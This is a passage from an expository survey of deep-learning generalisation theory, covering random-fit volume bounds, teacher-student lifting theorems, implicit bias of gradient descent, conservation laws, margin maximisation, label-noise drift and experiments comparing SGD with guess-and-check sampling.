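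−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where P is the probability that a random network fits the training set. They estimated P by treating the network as infinitely wide. For 10,000 MNIST digits sorted into two groups, the bound was 13.4%, and a trained convolutional network had an error of 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 images the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%.

A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. Coin flips would match all 10,000 labels with a far smaller probability, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The estimated P fell by many orders of magnitude as the researchers randomised more of the labels. This could explain why the same network can learn real labels and also memorise random ones, since only rare functions fit random labels. The bound covers trained networks only if gradient descent selects among fits roughly as random sampling would, which has to be tested by experiment.

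### Counting copies of a small network

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of the hypothesis for two-class problems in which a small teacher network generates the labels. The student has the same depth but is wider, and each of its weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The proof has three steps:

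1. Let p be the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. Such a student fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws.
2. The accepted network is therefore one of about 1/p networks drawn without looking at the data. A network with an error above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn).
3. It is unlikely that any of the 1/p candidates both fits the data and has an error above ε once n exceeds (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

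We must still show that p is not too small. A student computes the teacher's function if a few of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and give zero weight to all the other neurons, whose incoming weights can then take any value. Suppose the 11,301-parameter network is now used as a two-class classifier, and the teacher has two hidden layers of five neurons each. Copying the teacher fixes 55 parameters in the first layer, 505 in the second and 101 at the output, or 661 in total. The other 10,640 are free, so p is at least Q^(−661).

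If each weight has four possible values, about 9,300 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A guarantee for every network in the class would need about 157,000. With 20,000 examples, fits with an error above 10% almost always make up less than 10⁻⁷⁸ of all fits. The number of examples needed rises with numerical precision, from about 9,300 at two bits per weight to about 147,000 at 32 bits.

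The teacher has 91 parameters, but copying it fixes 661 parameters in the larger network, because each copying neuron must have zero weights from every spare neuron in the layer before it. Fewer parameters need to be fixed when each neuron has its own scaling factor, as with batch normalisation, because setting that one factor to zero switches off a spare neuron.

Buzaglo and colleagues explain the role of redundancy with an analogy to computer programs. In the analogy, all programs are strings of the same length, and the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. Any filler can follow a short program, so a random string is much more likely to start with a given short program than a given long one. If filler is not allowed, each program corresponds to one string, and short programs are no more likely than long ones.

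Nobody knows how small a teacher network could be and still produce the labels in a real dataset. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the actual error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, about 25%, if a network with a twentieth of its width and about 159,000 parameters could produce the labels. They could not check whether such a network exists, because training may fail to find it even if it does.

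### Continuous weights

If weights can be any real numbers, a random student has zero probability of copying a teacher's weights exactly, so the argument needs a region of students that nearly copy the teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues established such a region only for networks with one hidden layer, and had to assume that no training example lies too close to a point where a teacher neuron switches on or off. The theorem in *Deep lifts* covers ReLU networks of any depth.

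The theorem considers a student of width W and depth D whose parameters are uniformly distributed between −M and M, conditional on every training output being within τ of its label. The labels have no noise, and some teacher of width w < W and depth d ≤ D is within τ/2 of the true function on all inputs. With high probability, the chance that the student's prediction on a new input is off by more than τ is at most of order

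wdWD/n,

leaving out logarithms and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

The proof pads the teacher to depth D and then "lifts" it into the wider student. In each layer, w neurons carry the teacher's computation and the other W − w are spare. The parameters of a lifted network obey the following rules:

- Weights between carrying neurons, and the biases of those neurons, are within a small distance ρ of the teacher's.
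- Weights from carrying neurons to spare neurons are very close to zero, and the biases of spare neurons are close to −M, so the spare neurons are always off.
- Weights out of spare neurons can take any value between −M and M, because they only multiply zeros.

A typical layer has W(w + 1) restricted parameters. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, then 11,000 of the layer's about one million parameters are restricted.

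All lifted networks fit the training data, so the settings that fit occupy at least about (ρ/2M)^(wWD) of the parameter space. A setting with an error above t fits n random examples with a probability of at most e^(−tn), so on average the bad fits, meaning settings that fit the data but have an error above t, occupy at most e^(−tn) of the space. Bad fits are therefore a negligible share of all fits once t exceeds about wWD·ln(2M/ρ)/n. A small change in the weights can grow exponentially as it passes through the teacher's d layers, so ρ must shrink exponentially with d, and ln(1/ρ) grows in proportion to d.

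A guarantee for every fit has to use the VC dimension of the whole student class, which gives a bound of order W²D²/n. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, and again ignoring logarithms and constants, the numerator is 300,000 for random fits and 100 million for every fit. The bound for random fits is therefore about 330 times smaller, and bringing it down to 10% would take 3 million examples instead of a billion.

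However, with weights up to 1, ten inputs between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.01, the logarithms raise the 3 million to about 72 million, not counting the unspecified constant. The student has only about 10 million parameters. For the guarantee to hold with fewer examples than parameters, the student would need more than about 7,000 neurons per layer. The bound also grows with W and D, so it can show that extra size does limited harm, but not that it helps.

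### Corrupted labels

*Deep lifts* also covers training sets in which an adversary has changed m of the n labels by a bounded amount. The student must fit the corrupted labels too, but the theorem measures its error against the true function. The teacher no longer fits the training set, so the proof adds a narrow spike to its output at each corrupted input. Each spike takes four ReLU neurons, so spreading the spikes over D layers adds about 4m/D neurons per layer. The enlarged teacher fits every label and is wrong only inside the spikes, and the proof lifts it as before. The theorem does not imply that random fits contain these spikes. To make the spikes narrow enough, the limit M on the weights must grow as a power of n.

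The error bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, up to logarithms. In the example above wD is 100, so 100 corrupted labels double the bound. If a fixed fraction of the labels is corrupt, the bound no longer goes to zero as the sample grows, but approaches roughly W times that fraction. With a width of 1,000 and 1% corrupt labels, the limit is 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. For a wide network, the theorem is informative only when very few labels are corrupt.

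### When random fits have exactly zero error

For smooth networks a stronger result is possible. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, define the teacher-equivalent set as all student settings that compute the true function. They prove that a random exact fit has zero population loss, with probability 1, once the number of training examples reaches

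(dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the teacher-equivalent set) + 1.

The student must be able to compute the true function, the labels must have no noise, and the distribution of inputs must have a density. The outputs must also be analytic in both the weights and the inputs, which holds for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks.

For f(x) = abx with true slope 1, the parameter space has dimension 2 and the hyperbola ab = 1 has dimension 1, so the theorem assumes two examples. One example with x ≠ 0 is enough, because it determines ab.

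The model f(x) = abx + cx² shows the threshold more clearly. If the true function is x, the teacher-equivalent settings have ab = 1 and c = 0. They again form a curve, so the theorem requires three examples. With the single example x = 1, y = 1, the exact fits form the surface ab + c = 1. The teacher-equivalent curve has zero area on this surface, so a random exact fit is almost certainly wrong. A second example at another nonzero input forces c = 0 and ab = 1, so every exact fit is then correct.

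The proof compares dimensions:

1. Take any piece of the set of exact fits that contains a wrong setting. The function at that setting differs from the true one somewhere. Because both functions are analytic, they can agree only on a set of inputs with zero volume.
2. A new random input therefore almost certainly rules out part of the piece. If an analytic set cannot be split into smaller analytic sets, adding an equation that removes any part of it lowers its dimension by at least one.
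3. After n examples, the wrong fits have a dimension of at most the number of parameters minus n. The teacher-equivalent settings keep their dimension, because no example rules them out. Once the wrong fits have the lower dimension, they have zero volume within the set of exact fits.

In the model abx, no wrong fits remain after the first example. This count still allows for wrong fits of dimension 1, the same dimension as the hyperbola, so the theorem requires a second example.

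In the 11,301-parameter network with tanh neurons and a tanh teacher with two hidden layers of five, the same 661 conditions make a student copy the teacher. The teacher-equivalent set therefore has a dimension of at least 10,640, and 662 examples are enough for zero error. Yoshida and colleagues also claim that for deep linear networks, one example more than the number of teacher parameters is enough, whatever the student's size. Their proof uses a constant bias to cancel the contribution of the spare neurons, which fails because that contribution varies with the input. The claim is still true, because k + 1 examples in general position determine a linear function of k inputs with an intercept, and every teacher has at least k + 1 parameters.

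The sharp threshold assumes an exact fit, but real training stops at a small positive loss. Yoshida and colleagues show that settings within a small distance r of an exact fit have a population loss of order r², except for a share of them proportional to r. But a setting can have a low training loss without being close to an exact fit. If the loss rises very slowly around a set of wrong fits, the region around that set can take up more of the low-loss volume than the region around a higher-dimensional set of right ones. Singular learning theory therefore measures volume with the learning coefficient instead of the dimension.

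ReLU networks have no such threshold. Suppose the true function is zero, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model is a·max(0, x − b). If b is larger than every training input, the neuron outputs zero on all the data, so a can take any value. These settings fill a region with positive area, so wrong fits never have zero volume, however large the sample. Their errors shrink as the sample grows, because they are wrong only on inputs above the largest training input. With n uniformly distributed training inputs, this affects on average at most one new input in n + 1.

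### When the teacher is not small

All these guarantees need more examples than the teacher has parameters. Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, studied linear classifiers in the opposite situation, where the student has no spare parameters and there are far fewer examples than weights. In one of their two models, each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, and the two clouds are centred on opposite sides of the origin. They proved that when the number of examples n is a small enough fraction of the number of weights d, all but an exponentially small share of the exact fits have almost the same accuracy, which is poor in this setting.

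A rough calculation shows why. Let x be the overlap between a classifier's direction and the best one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With d weights, the share of directions with overlap x is roughly proportional to e^(−dx²/2). If each centre is one standard deviation from the origin, a classifier with a small overlap x is about e^(0.8nx) times as likely to fit all n examples as a perpendicular one. The product of these two factors is largest at x = 0.8n/d, so with a tenth as many examples as weights, the typical fit has an overlap of about 0.08 and classifies about 53% of new points correctly. Averaging the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, gives a classifier that is about 62% accurate, and the best possible classifier is 84% accurate.

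Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had concluded that good classifiers are abundant among exact fits. According to Chen and El Alaoui, that earlier analysis relied on an assumption that holds only if the distance between the clouds grows with the dimension. The typical fit does improve as the clouds move apart or the number of examples grows.

A true function with fine detail also needs a large teacher. *Deep lifts* derives a rate for smooth functions by choosing larger teachers as the sample size n grows. For a function of ten inputs with bounded first and second derivatives, the bound on the average error shrinks only like n^(−1/11), so halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

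### The choice of coordinates

Whether most parameters that fit the data generalise depends on the architecture and on the distribution the weights are drawn from. Alexander and colleagues proved this for matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of weight matrices and the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. They scaled the random weights so that the typical size of the product did not change with width. As the width grows, the entries of the product become independent Gaussian variables, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. In the limit of infinite width, weights drawn at random from those that fit the measurements do no better than weights drawn without regard to the data.

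Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, and the product is rescaled to a fixed size, the probability that a random fit is far from the truth falls in inverse proportion to depth. The result for width assumes a fixed tolerance for the training loss, and Alexander and colleagues note that a small enough tolerance at each width might still give good fits.

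The choice of coordinates can even favour the wrong function. Suppose f(x) = abx + cx², each parameter is −1, 0 or 1, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. Seven settings fit. Two have ab = 1 and c = 0 and compute x. The other five have ab = 0 and c = 1 and compute x², because a product of two weights can be zero in five ways. If a single weight s replaced ab, each function would have one setting. So if the true function is x, a setting chosen at random from those that fit is wrong with probability 5/7 in the product form and 1/2 with the single weight. A second example at x = 2, y = 2 rules out x² in both versions.

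## The view that the training algorithm selects the solution

Training starts from one parameter setting and follows the gradient of the loss, so the path determines which exact fit it reaches. On this view, networks generalise mainly because of implicit bias, the algorithm's tendency to end at particular minimisers even though all minimisers have the same loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) state this view strongly in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, writing that most global minima of the training loss would generalise badly but gradient descent leads to one that generalises well.

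Theorists have worked out exactly which solution training selects in several simple models. It is much less clear that this selection explains why large networks predict well, because the selected solution depends on the parametrisation, the loss, the optimiser, the step size and the starting point.

### One training example, several answers

The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the single training example x = (1, 2), y = 1 exactly for every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

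For squared loss, the gradient is the prediction error times the input. Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore moves only along (1, 2), and it stops at (0.2, 0.4), where that line meets the exact fits. Of all the exact fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. The same argument works for any linear regression with more weights than examples.

We can instead write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and train u₁ and u₂. The gradient for each u contains u as a factor, so with very small steps both grow exponentially, and u₂ grows at twice the rate because its input is twice as large. If both start at α, then u₂/α = (u₁/α)² throughout training. With α = 0.01, training ends at weights of about (0.007, 0.496). As α shrinks, the end point approaches (0, 0.5), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar,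 Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any number of weights and examples, provided the limit exists and fits the data.

Changing the optimiser has a similar effect. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount. All the methods below fit the training example, but they give different predictions for the input (1, 0).

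| Training method | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w, from 0 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent on u, from 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.007 |
| Gradient descent on u, from 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Coordinate descent on w, from 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| Sign gradient descent on w, from 0 | (⅓, ⅓) | ⅓ |

Squares rule out negative weights, but the answer changes even without that restriction. If each weight is a product ab, as in f(x) = abx, the model can compute the same functions as the original linear model. When a and b start at the same small value, training follows the same path as with squares. A redundant parametrisation can therefore change which function training learns, even if it adds no new functions. Whether this helps depends on the true function. If y depends only on x₂, (0, 0.5) is right and (0.2, 0.4) is wrong, but we can't tell from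 the training example whether that is so.

### A quantity that gradient descent conserves

In the model f(x) = abx, the starting values of a and b affect which solution training reaches. Suppose the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and write r for the error ab − 1. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate −rb and b at the rate −ra. The rate of change of a² − b² is then −2rab + 2rab = 0, so a² − b² keeps its starting value. A run from (a, b) = (1.5, 1) therefore ends where a² − b² = 1.25 and ab = 1, at about (1.34, 0.74).

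Gradient flow conserves a² − b² because of the rescaling symmetry. Rescaling moves the parameters in the direction (a, −b) without changing the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to that direction. Since a² − b² rises fastest in that same direction, gradient flow cannot change it. Zhao and colleagues compare such results to Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conserved quantities from symmetries.

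*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in this same model, any quantity conserved for every dataset must be constant on each connected piece of a curve a² − b² = c. For networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that the corresponding difference for each hidden neuron, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights, stays constant. These differences are usually small at the start, so the layers stay similar in size. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that such networks have no independent conserved quantities beyond those already known.

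Tran and colleagues find that transformers also have a conserved quantity in each attention head, where W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K stays constant. This matches the freedom to change basis between W_Q and W_K. They prove that no quantity is conserved in feedforward layers with the smooth activations GELU or SiLU, which have no rescaling symmetry.

Conservation of a² − b² can affect the learned function when the model has other parameters. For f(x) = abx + cx², training from (a, b) = (0.1, 5) gave a function that was mostly x, while training from (1, 0.5) gave one with more x². In the first run a² − b² starts at −24.99 and is conserved, so a² + b² stays above 24.99 and the slope ab always changes much faster than c.

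Real training takes finite steps, and one step of size η multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². If η = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the change is 0.25%, and it shrinks to zero as the error does. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a three-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits. The conserved quantities barely moved even at fairly large step sizes, and conservation failed only close to the point where training becomes unstable. Momentum, which most practitioners use, made the quantities less well conserved.

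### Maximum margin in classification

In regression, finite weights can fit the data exactly. In classification with the logistic loss, once the classifier gets every example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction affects the predicted class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limiting direction as the counterpart of the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights in regression.

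Soudry and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, this direction maximizes the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training example. They assume that some linear boundary through the origin separates the classes, that the step size is small enough, and that the loss is smooth and decreases with an exponential tail. The starting point does not affect the limiting direction.

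The proof relies on the tail of the loss, meaning how fast the loss falls as scores grow. Under the exponential loss, a correctly classified example with score m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). An example with score 1 therefore contributes e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one with score 2, and if the weights grow tenfold it contributes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples closest to the decision boundary matter, and the weights become a positive combination of them, which is the optimality condition for the maximum margin. If the loss fell off like 1/m instead, the closer example would contribute four times as much however large the weights became. More distant examples would keep their influence, and the limit would generally not be the maximum margin. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies this dependence on the tail.

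Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The gap typically shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all parameters are multiplied by c. Deep ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is correctly classified, a smoothed version of this margin never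 decreases under gradient flow. Any limiting direction of the parameters satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT) conditions for maximising the margin.

If a classifier has score f(x) = abx and the only example is x = 1 with label 1, the normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is largest, at ½, when a = b. By the conservation law, a² − b² stays fixed during training while a and b both grow without limit, so their ratio approaches 1 and the margin approaches ½.

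In linear networks the KKT conditions imply the maximum margin, but the guarantee for deep networks is weaker. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct deep networks in which gradient descent ends at a smaller margin. They also trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. With a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.0002 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, by which time the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ordinary training stops long before that, so a theorem about the limit may describe little of what a practical network has learned.

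The optimiser also determines which margin grows. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which set a separate step size for each weight, change which solutions training favours. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalises the result of Lyu and Li to other forms of steepest descent. Coordinate descent and sign gradient descent, for example, increase margins defined with different measures of the size of the weights.

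### Low rank in matrix factorisation

Theorists have studied implicit bias most closely in matrix factorisation, which replaces a and b in f(x) = abx with matrices. Gunasekar and colleagues tried to recover a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. They trained a matrix U so that UUᵀ matched the measurements, and made U large enough for UUᵀ to have any rank. Gradient descent still recovered the original matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps.

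They conjectured that, as the starting weights and step size approach zero, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved this when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that they give the same product in either order. The example with squared weights is the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

The general conjecture is false. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, considered a 2 × 2 matrix with off-diagonal entries of 1, a lower right entry of 0 and an unknown upper left entry. The nuclear norm is smallest when the unknown entry is 0. They proved that gradient flow, starting from balanced layers, instead drives this entry towards infinity with probability at least one half. As the entry grows, every norm grows without limit, but the matrix gets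 closer to rank 1. If the entry is 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a second counterexample to the claim that gradient descent selects the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and a better description of what it selects. The example is a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, all equal to 1 or 100. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has norm 400 and rank 2, but gradient flow from a starting point near zero ends at a fit with norm 20,002 and rank 1.

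Their explanation is that gradient flow learns one component at a time. Suppose every entry of a target matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 1 is observed, and gradient flow starts from 10⁻⁶ times the identity matrix. A component with eigenvalue μ stays near zero until a time of about ln(10⁶)/(2μ), then rises quickly. The larger component rises at about 3.5 and the smaller at about 6.9, so between those times the learned matrix has almost exactly rank 1. When some entries are missing, training can fit the observed ones before the later components grow. Li, Luo and Lyu prove that, under some technical conditions, gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start matches a greedy procedure that raises the rank by one whenever the current rank cannot fit the data. In factorisations with three or more layers, the starting weights don't need to be as small.

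Low rank helps if the true matrix has low rank. Alexander and colleagues contrast this success with their finding that random fits do no better than chance in very wide factorisations.

### Drift after the loss reaches zero

Gradient flow stops at the first minimiser it meets, but noisy training can continue to move. The clearest case is label noise, where the algorithm adds a fresh random error ε of size σ to the label at every step. For f(x) = abx with the training example x = 1, y = 1, the updates are

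a ← a − η(r − ε)b and b ← b − η(r − ε)a.

Each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(r − ε)². Near the hyperbola ab = 1, r is small, so the factor averages about 1 − η²σ². The noise therefore gradually shrinks a² − b², which gradient flow conserves, towards zero. The parameters fluctuate around the hyperbola and drift slowly along it towards a = b, the point (1, 1) on the positive branch. The trace of the Hessian, a² + b², falls to 2 there, its minimum on the hyperbola.

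With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a² − b² shrinks by a factor of e every 40,000 steps. In that time, a run that starts at (2, ½) would move to about (1.38, 0.72), and its trace would fall from 4.25 to about 2.4.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) explains why the random noise produces a steady drift in general. In directions where the loss curves, the noise pushes the parameters away from the minimiser set and the gradient pulls them back, so they fluctuate around it with a fixed spread. These fluctuations raise the loss more where the curvature is greater. The average increase is ησ²/4 times the trace of the Hessian when each step uses one example. The parameters drift as if they were descending this extra loss.

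Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved this in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, assuming a smooth model, a limit on the step size, and a condition that rules out very flat regions of high loss near the minimisers. Under these assumptions, training comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on curvature. For small steps, the penalty is the extra loss above divided by the number of examples per step. Larger steps penalise sharp directions disproportionately. For example, at η = 0.01, the penalty for a direction with curvature 100 is 39% higher than the trace formula gives.

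The drift takes far longer than the fitting. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves for its setting that, in the limit of small steps, the loss first falls exponentially fast. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the drift over about η⁻² steps, where η is the step size, so halving η quadruples the number of steps. It assumes that the minimiser set is smooth and that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it, which excludes points where branches cross.

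They also prove that the drift can help generalisation. Their example is linear regression with d inputs, only κ of which matter, where each weight is written as a difference of two squares. Training with label noise recovers the true weights from about κ ln d examples, whatever the starting point, while gradient descent from large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. For κ = 10 and d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, this is about 140 examples instead of a million.

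Ordinary training rarely adds label noise. The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from picking a few examples at each step, and with squared loss it vanishes at an exact fit, because the gradient of every example is zero there. Damian and colleagues note that ordinary stochastic gradient descent stays at a poor exact fit if it starts at one. The label-noise theorems alone therefore can't explain why standard training finds good solutions.

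### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a point a distance ρ uphill from the current parameters, produces a similar drift without noise. In f(x) = abx, the uphill move changes the balance between a and b, so the new gradient is no longer perpendicular to the direction of rescaling at the current parameters. Near the hyperbola, each step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηρ², by a calculation like the one for label noise. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e about every 20,000 steps, and the parameters again move towards a = b.

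In Dong and Cheng's framework, this drift stays within one class of equivalent settings, so it changes no predictions. Sun and Lin's 2026 generalisation bound is not evidence that such drift helps, because it requires ρ to be tiny and also holds for ordinary gradient descent.

### When the selected solution is wrong

Drift towards flat points can also make predictions worse. In f(x) = abx + cx² with the single training example x = 1, y = 1, the trace of the Hessian of the loss at an exact fit is a² + b² + 1. This is smallest at a = b = 0 and c = 1, where f(x) = x². If the true function is x and training has found it at a = b = 1 and c = 0, label noise or sharpness-aware training slowly replaces it with x².

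Something similar happens in the linear example with input (1, 2) and squared weights. Gradient descent from a tiny start ends near weights of (0, 0.5). The trace is 4(w₁ + 4w₂), which is 8 at (0, 0.5) and 4 at (1, 0). Label noise then moves the weights to (1, 0), where the trace is lower, and the prediction for the input (1, 0) rises from almost 0 to 1. The penalty on the trace depends on the size of each input, so in this example it favours the weight on the smaller input. In the sparse regression result of Li, Wang and Arora, all inputs have a similar size, and the same penalty selects the correct weights.

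Defenders can plausibly reply that architectures and optimisers have survived because their biases suit real data, but the theorems don't establish this. They identify which solution an algorithm selects in models much simpler than a modern network, often for infinitely small steps or infinitely long training. Razin and Cohen add that the bias depends on both the optimiser and the model, so a result for one architecture may not carry over to another. They found the same tendency towards low rank in experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. They suggest that a suitable notion of rank for modern architectures may be the key to explaining generalisation.

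More data reduces the influence of the bias. Once a second example determines the function f(x) = abx + cx², any drift changes only a and b, without changing their product.

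## Whether gradient descent chooses as random sampling would

On the volume view, gradient descent chooses among the functions that fit the data much as a random draw of parameters would, while on the algorithm view it chooses much better. Experiments partly support both. Random sampling also favours the functions that training finds most often, but in the cleanest direct test, networks drawn at random made more than four times as many mistakes as well-trained ones.

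### What each view predicts

Let P_B(f) be the probability that a random parameter setting computes the function f, given that it fits the training data. Let P_SGD(f) be the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), started from random weights, ends at f. The volume view predicts that the two probabilities are about equal, so random fits and trained networks should have similar test errors, and changing the optimiser should matter little. The algorithm view predicts a gap that depends on the optimiser, the step size and the starting weights. The degeneracy view predicts, more narrowly, that among regions with equal loss, training should favour the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ, as the Bayesian posterior does under the free-energy formula.

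Random sampling and gradient flow give different average solutions for the model f(x) = abx + cx² with the single training example x = 1, y = 1. If we draw a, b and c from standard Gaussians and keep only the draws that fit the example almost exactly, the average function is about 0.32x + 0.68x², which gives 3.4 at x = 2. Gradient flow from starting points with the same Gaussian distribution ends on average at about 0.54x + 0.46x², which gives 2.9. Random sampling puts more weight on x² because a product of two Gaussian variables is usually close to zero. Gradient flow changes a and b as well as c to fit the example, so ab ends up larger on average.

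### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated both probabilities for real architectures. They used two-class tasks and treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed test set. For each setting they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from random starting weights, usually stopping at the first pass through the data with no training errors, and counted how often each function came up.

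Drawing that many random fits of a real training set is infeasible, so they approximated P_B with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on tasks that included handwritten digits, clothing images and film reviews. P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions that fit the same data. The few functions with high P_B had low error, and training mostly found these functions. Among them, P_B was strongly correlated with the probability that training finds a given function, both for SGD and for four variants such as Adam.

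The optimiser still had measurable effects. For example, changing Adam's batch size changed the distribution, though changing the learning rate could compensate. Mingard and colleagues treat such effects as second-order corrections, because they think the architecture mostly determines which function the network learns.

This is the best evidence for the volume view, but it has two weak points. First, it relies on a Gaussian process, so Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay close to the infinite-width limit. They cite a study by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences between trained and Bayesian networks of finite width. Second, counting only works for common functions, because a million training runs will rarely produce any particular function with a probability below 10⁻⁶. With squared loss, Mingard and colleagues compared the probabilities only of functions that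 both methods had found. If most of the posterior were spread over functions too rare to appear twice, this comparison would miss it, and the typical random fit could be much worse than the common functions.

### Guess and check on 16 images

Guess and check avoids the Gaussian approximation by drawing weights at random until the network fits the training data. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that gradient-free optimisers reach test accuracy comparable to SGD when there are few training examples. They concluded that the architecture and its loss surface explain generalisation without any bias from gradient descent.

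Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With each weight drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as Chiang et al. had done, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the standard scaling, which draws smaller weights in wider layers, SGD's average rose to 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

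The scale of the weights doesn't matter when guessing weights at random, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged. It matters a great deal for SGD, because large weights give large outputs. Once the network classifies every image correctly, these large outputs make the loss close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so training stops with the decision boundary still close to some images.

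Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them. This is direct evidence that SGD moves away from typical random fits towards better ones.

They then varied the size of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, and fitted 100 networks at each size and sample size, on four training subsets.

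- **Width.** SGD improved as the layers became wider. Guess and check stayed about the same, as did the probability that a random network fits the data. The benefit of width in these tests therefore came from the optimiser.
- **Depth.** Guess and check got worse with every added layer, and SGD got worse or stayed level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Since the two methods behaved alike, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

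Chiang et al. reported that width also helps random networks. They compared networks with similar training loss after dividing the outputs by the product of the layers' weight norms. Peleg and Hein argue that losses normalised this way are not comparable between widths. When they divided instead by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend at fixed loss reversed. Their main results use plain average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

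The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions. Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training at the first pass without errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, which gave SGD time to move the boundary away from the training images. After a single pass, Peleg and Hein's SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of the guessed networks, but were still more accurate at equal loss. Longer training therefore explains only part of the gap.

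### Why guessing works only on tiny tasks

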